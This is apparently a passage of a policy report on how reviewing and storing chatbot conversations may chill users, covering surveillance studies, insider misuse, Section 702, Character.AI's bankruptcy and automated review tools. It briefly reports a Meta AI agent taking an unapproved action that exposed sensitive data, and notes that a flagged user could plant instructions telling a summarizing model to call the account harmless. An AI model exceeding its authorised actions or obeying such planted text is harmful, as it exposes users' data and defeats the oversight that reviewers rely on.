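A user who expects a stranger to read a conversation later may decide not to have it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect when it deters lawful speech or enquiry. The term covers a novelist who drops a scene about poisoning a reservoir for fear of a police visit, but not someone who is deterred from actually poisoning one.

Judges disagree about how seriously to take such effects. Germany's Constitutional Court worried in 2010 that storing everyone's records could give people a vague, threatening feeling of being watched. The US Supreme Court has been more sceptical. According to Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), it rejected a challenge to army data-gathering in 1972 because the plaintiffs had shown no specific harm, and in 2013 it called similar fears about internet surveillance "too speculative". Both courts were partly guessing,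 because it is hard to measure how many questions people decide not to ask.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. PRISM was already several years old, but the public now knew more about it, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the news.

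Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs, dirty bombs and the Taliban, chosen using a government list of terrorism keywords. The articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.8 million before the disclosures to about 2.2 million afterwards.

Fear can't explain all of that, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15% in June 2013. Penney compared 30 of the more sensitive terrorism articles with 23 articles on domestic security agencies and similar subjects, which few people would be afraid to read. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26% that month and views of the security articles by 19%. (Penney calls the 19% fall statistically insignificant, but the paper's appendix marks it as significant.) In a second model, which allows for similarity between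 neighbouring months, the falls are 25% and 7%. Depending on the model, the fall that might reflect fear is between 7 and 18 percentage points. Some of that could have another cause, since the Boston Marathon bombing in April may have raised interest in terrorism that would have subsided by summer anyway.

Penney also suggests that the effect may be permanent, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the analysis includes all 48 articles, views drop in June 2013 and then keep growing at a rate not clearly different from before. They decline month by month only if the article on Hamas is left out. Penney had a good reason to exclude it, since two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership, but a finding that depends on excluding one article is fragile. The data also can't show whether people went without the information or read it somewhere else.

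*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) examined Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a friend. After the Snowden disclosures, searches for terms with a high rating for government trouble fell by roughly 10%. Americans did not noticeably cut back on terms that might cause trouble with a friend, but people in the other countries did. The same analysis for June 2012, when nothing had leaked, found no change.

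The weakness is that the data come from Google Trends, which gives a term's popularity relative to other searches, not the number of searches. The estimate has also varied between versions of the paper. Penney quotes the same researchers for a fall of 5%. The statistics blog StatsChat discussed a 2014 version in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), describing a small but definite change in the United States and none elsewhere. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

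Both studies make it fairly likely that the news deterred some people from looking up lawful subjects, but most of the reading and searching continued. Both also concern a government, and people might fear a company less, at least until they learn that it may report them to the police.

### Telling people that someone is watching

Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out the effects of other events in June 2013, so other researchers have run experiments that randomly choose who is told about surveillance. In January 2015 Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University, showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State. About half of them first read, three times, that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Stoycheff then asked participants how likely they were to comment on the post, share it, like it or write their own.

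The warning made no difference overall. Its effect depended on both whether people thought surveillance was justified and whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Those who considered surveillance necessary spoke up only when they felt they were in the majority, which is striking because they had said they had nothing to hide. But an effect that appears only when three factors combine, in a sample of 255, could easily be chance. Stoycheff told Quartz that "a lot more work needs to be done".

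A later experiment by Stoycheff, with 540 Americans, tested something closer to the difference between blocking a message and reviewing a history. Some participants read a website policy that mentioned cookies, which track visitors, and others read one that mentioned content moderation. Both policies provoked negative feelings, but only the one mentioning cookies made people hold back. Adding a national security justification eased some of the fear but didn't make people hold back less. If chatbot users react the same way, telling them that reviews exist for safety may make them feel better about the reviews without making them more candid.

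The most careful experiment so far is Festic, Büchi and colleagues' *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). In it, 827 Swiss internet users answered 19 short questionnaires over six weeks in 2023. Before each questionnaire, randomly chosen participants saw a description of how companies or governments collect and analyse people's data. After seeing one, people felt less comfortable than usual searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details. But people who saw more of these descriptions over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer.

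This could mean that the effect wears off. However, the study randomized each questionnaire separately, so most people probably saw a similar number of accounts, which would make a cumulative effect hard to detect. The study also measured people's comfort, not their behavior, and someone can feel uneasy about a search and run it anyway.

Festic and colleagues list several earlier studies that found little or no effect. Other researchers taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about online tracking and found no significant effect on their behaviour. A two-wave survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found no direct chilling effect on expression from the city's national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, managed their privacy more carefully as a result, and became more politically active. O'Neal (2015) therefore overstated the evidence in a summary for the Brennan Center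 by writing that studies present "one consistent conclusion". Publicity about surveillance seems to make some people hold back some of the time, usually by a modest amount.

### What people tell chatbots anyway

Chatbot users say they are worried but share sensitive information anyway. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they answered 40 on average, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health advice, 35% for their personal finances and 27% for mental health support.

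Researchers call this gap between worry and behaviour the privacy paradox. Review may still affect what people ask, because a survey of current users misses anyone who has already quit out of worry. The survey also couldn't show what the remaining users left out. Someone might discuss a divorce freely and never mention an urge to hurt their former husband.

Some evidence suggests that people hold certain subjects back. In a survey summarised in *PrivacySIM* (2026), 277 chatbot users reported often sharing details of their work and education but rarely sharing passwords, criminal records, religion or political views. The summary doesn't give their reasons. In many cases these subjects may have been left out because they were irrelevant rather than out of fear, since most people have no criminal record and a request for help with a spreadsheet seldom involves religion.

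In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, participants said they told a chatbot things they would not tell another person because it felt private and did not judge them. Those who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more careful. Some did use temporary chats or services that need no account, and one had mental health conversations only with Claude because of Anthropic's reputation for privacy. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have much the same rule for deleting personal chats, so reputation may influence people more than the retention rules do.

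Users also value their stored history. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026), a participant who had talked to a chatbot about grief felt understood partly because it remembered earlier conversations. Most participants did nothing to protect their privacy, although a few avoided voice conversations because they feared getting absorbed and saying too much. A user who values that memory would probably object if a company deleted everything after a week, even though a longer history gives a reviewer more to read.

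Others confide in chatbots because they have no alternative. Participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) saw chatbots as cheaper and more accessible than therapy, and tended to think the benefits outweighed the risks. One lived in a very rural area with few therapists, and another knew people for whom these tools were "pretty much all they have". Continued use by people in this position is poor evidence that they don't mind who reads their conversations.

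### Storage, human readers or the police?

None of these studies compared people who expected a reviewer to see last week's messages with people who expected one to see last year's, so it is a guess that longer look-back windows discourage more questions. The guess seems reasonable, since a longer history reveals more. But users can react only to a limit they know about, and the companies publish none.

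The evidence on whether storage alone changes behaviour is old. In 2008, opponents of Germany's six-month storage law commissioned the polling firm Forsa to ask about 1,000 Germans how they would react to it. About half said the law would probably keep them from phoning or emailing a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor. About 11% said they had already refrained from a call or message. The companies stored only who had contacted whom, so the poll suggests that people may hold back even when nobody records what they say. But the sponsors had an interest in a high figure, and the gap between what half of them predicted and what 11% reported is a reason to distrust such predictions.

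The interviews suggest that the prospect of a human reader might strongly affect what people ask, because people confide in chatbots partly to avoid another person's judgement. None of these studies tested this by telling some users that only software would check their messages and others that a person might.

Evidence is mixed on whether people especially fear the authorities. After Snowden's disclosures, Americans avoided search terms that might cause trouble with the government but not those that might embarrass them in front of a friend. But when Tran and colleagues asked people to judge short scenarios in which their ChatGPT conversations went to an outside party, people objected about equally whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency, and whether the purpose was to fight terrorism or to personalise advertising. Whether the recipient got all their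 conversations or only those on one subject also made no detectable difference, and this comparison is the nearest any of these studies came to testing breadth.

Each participant judged 30 nearly identical scenarios, so some may have stopped noticing the details. They still rated secret collection about four points less appropriate, on a 100-point scale, than collection with their consent. They rated collection they were only informed about roughly the same as collection they had consented to. A company could take this as support for clear notice of reviews, although the difference is small and none of the scenarios involved the company's own reviewers.

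Notifying users individually might have a stronger effect. Marthews and Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), compare mass surveillance with a police car parked beside the road. The car makes drivers nervous because it suggests that the police are interested in them in particular, while mass surveillance is general by definition. By the same reasoning, a user who learned that a reviewer had read their chats would probably become more guarded than one who had only seen a general policy.

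This makes it harder to decide whether to notify users after a reviewer has cleared them. The EU's Court of Justice expects public authorities to notify people in a comparable position, but some users would surely stop confiding in the chatbot if they were told. If the company said nothing and users learned of the reviews from a leak or a lawsuit, they might react as people did in June 2013.

OpenAI could study these reactions in its own records. In mid-2025, its users heard that a court had ordered it to keep chats they had deleted. In February 2026, they heard that its staff had debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. The first story was about storage, and the second was about human reading and referral. A program could count how many conversations touched on illness, drugs or violent thoughts in the weeks around each date without showing anyone the text. The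 February figures would be harder to interpret, because a mass shooting itself changes what people ask about. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen users a shorter look-back window, tell them about it, and see whether their questions changed.

### Can oversight encourage people to speak?

People might speak more freely if they trust a company to deal with abuse. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, reports that laws against cyberbullying may make women more willing to share content online, although critics expected such laws to silence people. Festic and colleagues cite a study of a German law against online hate speech, based on more than 7 million comments on ten Facebook pages. In the two months after the law took effect, the share of deleted comments rose slightly, but the study found no other sign of self-censorship in the number or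 tone of comments.

The comparison with chatbots is weak, though. A woman who posts less on social media because of harassment benefits directly when the platform removes her harassers. Nobody else is present in a conversation with ChatGPT, so reviewing other users' accounts doesn't make her conversation safer. She might still prefer a company that tries to stop stalkers from using its product, but that gives her no reason to confide in it. The benefit would be clearer in group chats or shared workspaces.

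### Who would hold back?

In the same article, Penney reports that women and younger people are more likely to be chilled, and less likely to take steps to defend themselves. Festic and colleagues found that women, older people and the less educated felt less comfortable online in general, but found no evidence that the accounts of surveillance affected them more than others. The two studies don't establish which groups are most sensitive. Penney also found that people hold back when someone else in their social network faces legal action. If this applies to chatbots, a wrongful referral might also make the user's friends hold back.

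Profession matters too. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the Snowden disclosures. Writers who had censored themselves may have been more likely to respond, so the figure for all members could be lower. Tran and colleagues note that worries about chat data have led many organisations in medicine and journalism to use open models, which they can run on their own machines. This can protect a newspaper's sources if it has technical staff, but it usually isn't an option for a patient using a phone.

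None of these studies included security or biology researchers, who have a more specific reason to worry because their ordinary vocabulary sets off classifiers. A virologist who expects a flag on every third question might stop asking or rephrase each question so carefully that the answer becomes useless, and either would slow defensive work.

People with violent thoughts are the hardest case. A new father may keep having unwanted images of dropping his baby down the stairs. Such thoughts are common and seldom mean that the parent is dangerous, but they are frightening, and he may never have told anyone. A chatbot can tell him that the thoughts are treatable and suggest a doctor, but he has good reason not to ask if he expects a reviewer to read the message and call the police or social services.

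Silence from people with violent thoughts can also make others less safe, because a small number of them act on those thoughts. Someone who confides might accept help or reveal a plan that a reviewer could pass on in time, but if he has learned to say nothing, the classifier has nothing to flag. Reviewing more conversations could therefore lead a company to detect fewer threats if it scared enough of these people away. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and some would-be attackers keep using a chatbot after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

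Even a small chilling effect could affect more people than the flags do. In the invented service with 100 million accounts, a classifier wrongly flags about 100,000. If a quarter of the users used it for mental health support, and fear of review led 1 in 100 of those to stop, 250,000 people would lose that support. Losing a chatbot is usually a smaller harm than having a stranger read a year of conversations. Some of the 250,000 might also be better off seeing a doctor, though that was not much of an option for the participant in the rural area.

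Some people who hold back will move to another service instead of going without. The search engine DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, gained traffic after June 2013, though by the end of that year it still had only about 0.4% of Google's. Chatbot users can also run an open model at home, where no company can flag anything. That option is at least as useful to someone planning an attack as it is to a journalist with a confidential source.

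## How do stored conversations get misused or put to new uses?

A user who decides not to confide in a chatbot is guessing that someone might later use the record in a way they would hate. Chat archives are too new to show whether that guess is right, but some employees have used their access to older stores of email, phone records and home video for personal ends, a danger known as insider risk. Some organisations have also kept finding new uses for such data after collecting it for another purpose, which critics call mission creep.

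### Employees who looked

In July 2010 Google dismissed an engineer at one of its offices near Seattle after receiving complaints. According to Gawker, which broke the story that September, he had gone into the accounts of at least four teenagers he knew through a local technology group. When a 15-year-old boy would not tell him the name of a new girlfriend, the engineer found it in the boy's Google Voice call logs and threatened to phone her. His job was to keep Google's services running, which gave him access to their databases. Google said it would spend much more time auditing its logs.

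Ring, the doorbell-camera company that Amazon now owns, gave its staff far wider access. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that for a time every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, could watch any customer's videos whether or not their work required it. Over about three months in 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, a supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring dismissed him only after the supervisor noticed which customers he was watching. The company settled with the commission for $5.8 million.

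In September 2013 the inspector general of the NSA gave a US senator a list of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, many of them to check on partners or former partners. One military analyst searched six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. Another man listened to the calls of women abroad for about five years, until one of them told another government employee that she suspected it. A woman reported herself after putting a number from her husband's phone under surveillance because she thought he was having an affair. The agency learned of several cases only through confessions, so the true number is probably higher than 12.

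The Twitter case probably did the most damage. According to US prosecutors, an engineer named Ali Alzabarah looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 on behalf of people working for the Saudi government, and some of the accounts belonged to its critics. His job did not require him to see the data, which included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses and can be enough to identify an anonymous dissident. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him. The company confronted him that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted a second employee, Ahmad Abouammo, a media partnerships manager who had taken a luxury watch and large payments from the same group.

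### Would the usual controls have worked?

Access logs show who opened which records. Two-person approval requires a colleague to agree before anyone opens a record. A limited search tool shows users only the records from their assigned cases. The table gives a judgement of how well each control would have worked.

| Case | Logging | Two-person approval | Limited search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | Only if someone had compared the logs with his assigned work | Yes for routine access, less so for urgent repairs | No, since he could go straight to the databases |
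| Ring, 2017 | Yes, since the viewing was frequent and followed an obvious pattern | Yes, if the approver took it seriously | Yes |
| NSA, 2003–2013 | Yes, when someone checked, as one audit showed | Mostly | Partly, since an analyst can invent a reason |
| Twitter, 2015 | Yes, but possibly too late | Probably, unless the approver was an accomplice | Only if it also applied to engineers |

Logging would have helped in every case, provided someone read the logs. The NSA caught its first-day offender because someone checked what new users were searching for. Google presumably had similar records of its engineer's activity, but it learned about him from outside the company. The commission alleged that Ring could not say how many other employees had done the same thing because it had not monitored access at all.

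Logs also come too late when nobody can undo the harm. Once a government has a dissident's phone number, Twitter's ability to prove who looked it up does little to help the dissident. Two-person approval can stop misuse before it happens, which is much the same reason the EU's Court of Justice wants an independent body to approve police searches in advance. But the second person may not care. The Ring supervisor who thought that kind of viewing was normal would presumably have approved it.

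The Google and Twitter engineers are the most difficult cases for an AI company, because neither man was hired to read users' data. A rule about which moderators may open a flagged account, and how many days back they may read, would not have applied to them. Someone who can reach the database directly can read everything the company has not yet deleted. If a company lets its moderators read 30 days of history but stores four years, an engineer with direct access can still read all four years.

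### AI companies so far

There seems to be no public case of someone at an AI company reading users' chats out of curiosity or for gain. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company has little reason to announce that it dismissed an employee for prying. Google's dismissal of such an employee became public because a gossip site found out about it.

Bort (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires employee for using confidential info on prediction markets* that OpenAI had dismissed someone for using its confidential information to trade on sites such as Polymarket. The case involved company information, not users' chats, but it shows that AI companies occasionally employ people who will misuse their access for money.

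Many outsiders also see chats as part of their ordinary work. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors come across personal details while assessing conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what they see and has rules for handling what gets through. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) describes September 2026 reports that contractors checking Microsoft Copilot's image editor could see users' prompts and uploaded photos. Some of the material was sexual or possibly illegal, though the contractors only had to judge whether the edits were accurate. These contractors did nothing wrong by looking, but each additional reader of users' chats is another person who could misuse them, and people who read chats to improve a product need controls as much as those who read them to catch criminals.

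Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that in 2026 an AI agent at Meta took an unapproved action that exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident. Two-person approval would have helped only if it had covered the agent's actions as well as the employees' requests, and companies now give agents a great deal of routine work on their internal systems.

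### The FBI and messages collected for another purpose

Mission creep is harder to spot than misuse by an insider, because each step usually has a respectable reason and official approval. The best-documented example is Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners' communications that was at issue in the Hasbajrami case. The FBI, which is both a police force and an intelligence agency, receives some of the collected messages, and for years its agents could also search them for evidence of ordinary crime.

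Some searches had little to do with foreigners. A ruling by the court that oversees the programme, released in May 2023, described searches on 133 people arrested around the protests that followed George Floyd's killing, and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the donor search said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department later found that only eight of the search terms had enough foreign connection to justify their use.

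The official counts come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The 2023 to 2025 figures are in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the 2022 figure is in a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the 2021 figure is in an earlier edition of ODNI's report.

| Year to the end of November | FBI queries about Americans | Change |
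|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The steepest fall in FBI searches of Section 702 messages came before Congress acted. A single investigation, into foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure, produced much of the 2021 total, so the drop in 2022 overstates how much agents' habits changed. But in 2021 the FBI had also changed its search software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 messages, which had previously been included by default. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The change to the default may have prevented more searches than any court has.

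In April 2024 Congress turned several of these controls into law. It also largely banned searches whose only purpose is to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties to preserve or hand over evidence. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" among staff who were adjusting to the new rules. (It describes the 34% rise in 2025 as slight.)

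The figures count distinct search terms, so a person with a passport number, two phone numbers and several email addresses may be counted many times. If one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50. Of the 7,413 queries in 2025, at least 3,934 concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation, and at least 786 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as a likely victim of hacking.

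Access tightened, but the archive grew and the permitted purposes for collection expanded. The 2024 law added international drug trafficking to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence, and in April 2025 the court approved collection for that purpose. The number of foreign targets rose about 30%, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, though the FBI receives messages for only about 3% of them. Searches under one exception, for meeting duties to disclose evidence, rose from 113 to 1,081 in a year. Those searches can help defendants, and ODNI says their number depends on how many court cases need them, but the increase illustrates why searches under each exception should be counted separately.

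Congress has still not required a warrant. According to Proton, a company that sells encrypted email, an amendment requiring one failed in the House in 2024 in a 212-212 tie. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the three-year renewal the House passed in April 2026 included new penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement.

### Councils and school places

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies. Ministers defended it largely by pointing to terrorism and serious crime, but it also let local councils use covert surveillance to prevent or detect any crime, however minor, or to prevent disorder.

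In 2008 officials from Poole council, on the south coast of England, secretly watched a family for about three weeks because they suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. They followed the mother's car and noted the family's movements. The parents had told the truth, and in 2010 a tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful. The council had used the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which other councils used against people who dropped litter or let their dogs foul the pavement. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted more than 8,000 council operations under the Act over two years.

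In 2012, Parliament responded by requiring councils to get a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance and, for the most part, limiting its use to offences that carry at least six months in prison. Physically following a family differs from searching an archive, so the case is weak evidence about storage, but it is a useful warning about how a purpose is worded. A usage policy that lets reviewers open old chats to "enforce our terms" sets no minimum level of seriousness, as with the council power before 2012, because a company's terms cover both weapons of mass destruction and shared passwords.

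### Are chat records following the same path?

Anthropic's privacy policy already allows a new use of flagged conversations. Consumers can opt out of having their conversations train its models, but the opt-out doesn't cover flagged ones. *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety Review Carve-Out*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quoted the policy in May 2026. Anthropic said it would use flagged conversations even after an opt-out to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies "or advance AI safety research".

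The first two purposes are close to the reason for the flag, but "research" is a much broader term. If the invented example is any guide, most of the people affected are innocent, so a safety model trained on such chats would learn largely from novelists, nurses and worried parents who had told the company not to train on their conversations. A decent defence is that a classifier needs to learn from mistaken flags to stop making them, so training on one novelist's chat may keep the next novelist from being wrongly flagged. That argument is strongest where a reviewer has marked the flag as wrong. It does not explain why the novelist should have no say, or why Anthropic could not ask for permission.

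A change in rules can also give an old record a new use. After OpenAI loosened its criteria for notifying the police, it could in principle apply the new criteria to older chats and report a message that would not have qualified when the user wrote it.

Governments are asking for chats too, though not yet in large numbers. OpenAI published these figures for July to December 2025:

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed |
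|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and other non-content data | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Content of chats or files | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts in six months, on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and it disclosed the content of about 85. It turned down or could not meet nine of the ten emergency requests. These figures exclude national security demands, which American law lets the company report only as a range, in this case 0 to 249. The small numbers are evidence against the idea that police already treat ChatGPT as a general archive of suspects' thoughts.

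But the table covers government requests to OpenAI. It has no row for referrals, the use most closely tied to retrospective review. Adding one would show whether referrals are growing. Anthropic is no more specific about what it passes on. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

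Private lawsuits can also put stored conversations to new uses, as the order to preserve ChatGPT logs for The New York Times's lawsuit showed. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a business dispute in which a court quoted at length from a chief executive's conversations with an AI tool. He had asked it for ways to avoid a large payment to the former owners of a company his firm had bought, and the judge compared its suggestions with what he then did. Courts have always read incriminating letters, but AI conversations can also record someone thinking through a plan step by step, which people seldom do in letters.

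Companies may be most tempted to put stored conversations to new use in advertising. Scripps News quotes a former OpenAI researcher who called ChatGPT's stored conversations an "archive of human candor" and warned that an advertising business built on them would create incentives to manipulate users. This is a prediction, not evidence that OpenAI has used old chats this way.

### When the archive changes hands

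Any limit a company sets on its own reviewers depends on the company surviving to enforce it. Character Technologies, which runs the companion-chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) asked what would happen to millions of private conversations. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and the app and its users' chats were among the few things it could sell.

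In Character.AI's bankruptcy case, the Justice Department official who supervises bankruptcies, along with 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on whether and how to sell personal data. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company replied that its privacy policy already permitted a transfer. This matters because American bankruptcy law requires an ombudsman mainly when a sale would break the seller's privacy policy. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, an ombudsman advised the court before it approved the sale of customers' DNA data.

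The states also set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract. The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the deal depended on a court order letting the chats move without asking users for consent again. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on a name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

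Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business in December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the total bid at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and the number of American accounts at roughly 21 million. If all the cash were for those accounts, it would come to a little over a dollar each. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the app or the chat histories. By then, 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale. The judge set a hearing for 7 and 8 December on whether to approve it.

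Character.AI disputes how people have described the deal. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the chats were moving with the app so that users could keep their characters and histories. It also said that no accounts of under-18s would transfer, which removes the states' main complaint, about some 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors. Both points are fair. Many users would be upset to lose their histories, and deleting everything would have been a strange way to protect those who wanted to keep using the app.

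The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has promised to maintain Character.AI's standards, but unless the court makes that promise binding, it could later write a privacy policy with a longer look-back window or a lower threshold for opening old chats. The states essentially asked that the old commitments bind the new owner. An attorney general doesn't usually have to ask this about a phone company's records, because phone companies are regulated and seldom sold to shell companies formed a day earlier.

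### The Florida arrest

At the end of September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman at her home over messages she had typed to Claude. Most of what the public knows comes from the arrest report and the sheriff. According to the report, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she mentioned getting a new gun and, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), called the situation a "last chance". Investigators wrote that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and that a human team reviewed them because they were so serious and then told the police. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary".

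Anthropic has confirmed none of this, and Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reported that it had made no public comment on the case. Its published policies are consistent with the police account, but they do not prove that events happened in that order or that the company used its emergency procedure. TechSpot and Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, both go beyond the record by stating that the company judged the threat credible, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

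The two published policies also set different thresholds. Constantin quotes the privacy policy, which lets Anthropic share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Anthropic's policy on government requests makes a narrower exception for emergencies that involve imminent physical harm or death. A threat to shoot people, followed by mention of a gun, would probably meet both thresholds, while a threat to burn down an empty warehouse next spring might meet only the first.

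Based on the police account, the look-back was very short. The two messages were about a day apart, and nobody has said that Anthropic opened anything older. But a reviewer who had seen only the first message would not have known about the gun.

The charge is more troubling than the report to the police. Prosecutors accuse her of making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida. TechSpot notes that the law applies only if the writer made the threat in a way that lets another person view it. Writing the same sentence in a private paper diary probably would not meet that condition. Nobody else was in the conversation with Claude, so only people with access to Anthropic's records could view the message. The prosecution may therefore have to argue that the company's ability to review chats is part of what made the message a crime. The arguments in the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State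 cases were about whether chats could have warned of violence, whereas here the chat itself is the alleged offence. The court had set her arraignment, where she would enter a plea, for 2 November, and she may have good defences.

Tom's Hardware counted the Florida woman's conversation with Claude as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August (linked from Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, 2026).

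### New uses that people want

Not every new use of a stored conversation is an abuse. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the authorities arrested him. Few people would say that his expectation of privacy should have prevented the report.

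Victims are now suing companies for doing too little with the information they had. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit in which a woman says that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that a human team reviewed it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She alleges that OpenAI warned none of them. If what she says is accurate, OpenAI intruded on the man's privacy without any benefit to the people he was targeting.

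Legislatures can also properly widen the purposes for which data is used. Congress added drug trafficking to Section 702 in a public statute, a court then had to approve the collection, and ODNI reports every year on how the agencies use it. Opponents can at least see the policy, argue about it and vote against the people who passed it. Parliament also acted openly when it limited council surveillance, after newspapers had reported on Poole.

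AI companies mostly expand how they use stored conversations by editing a policy page, as Anthropic did with its rule on opening retained conversations and OpenAI did with its referral criteria. The new rule may be better, as the one for referrals probably was. But a company can edit its policy without the consent of anyone outside it, and the change usually applies to conversations it has already stored. The woman in Florida could have read Anthropic's privacy policy before she typed anything, but someone whose 2023 chats are still on a server can't read the policy that will apply to those chats in 2028.

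## Can old conversations be checked without company staff reading them?

A company can quickly change its policy on who may open old chats, so some engineers have tried to build the limit into the system. In their designs, software searches the stored conversations and people see only a summary, a count or a label. This can greatly reduce how much an AI company's staff read, but in most of the designs someone may still read the text. The strictest designs are available only to businesses.

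### Summaries and clusters

Anthropic's hierarchical summarization is already a kind of automated review of past conversations. It summarizes each interaction, then the whole account. This suits misuse such as click farming, where each click on an advertisement looks innocent and the fraud is visible only across many clicks. A reviewer can read the account summary first and open the transcripts only if something in it looks wrong.

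If a model's summary makes a harmless user look dangerous, the reviewer will probably open the transcript and notice the mistake, but if it leaves out something dangerous, the reviewer will close the case without noticing. The flagged user also writes much of the text that the model summarizes, and could include instructions telling it to describe the account as harmless.

Anthropic built another tool, Clio, to learn how people use Claude without reading their chats, and described it publicly in December 2024. It works in four steps:

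1. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops any cluster with too few users.
3. Claude gives each cluster a title and a summary, then sorts the clusters into broader categories.
4. Claude checks the results for private information before staff browse them.

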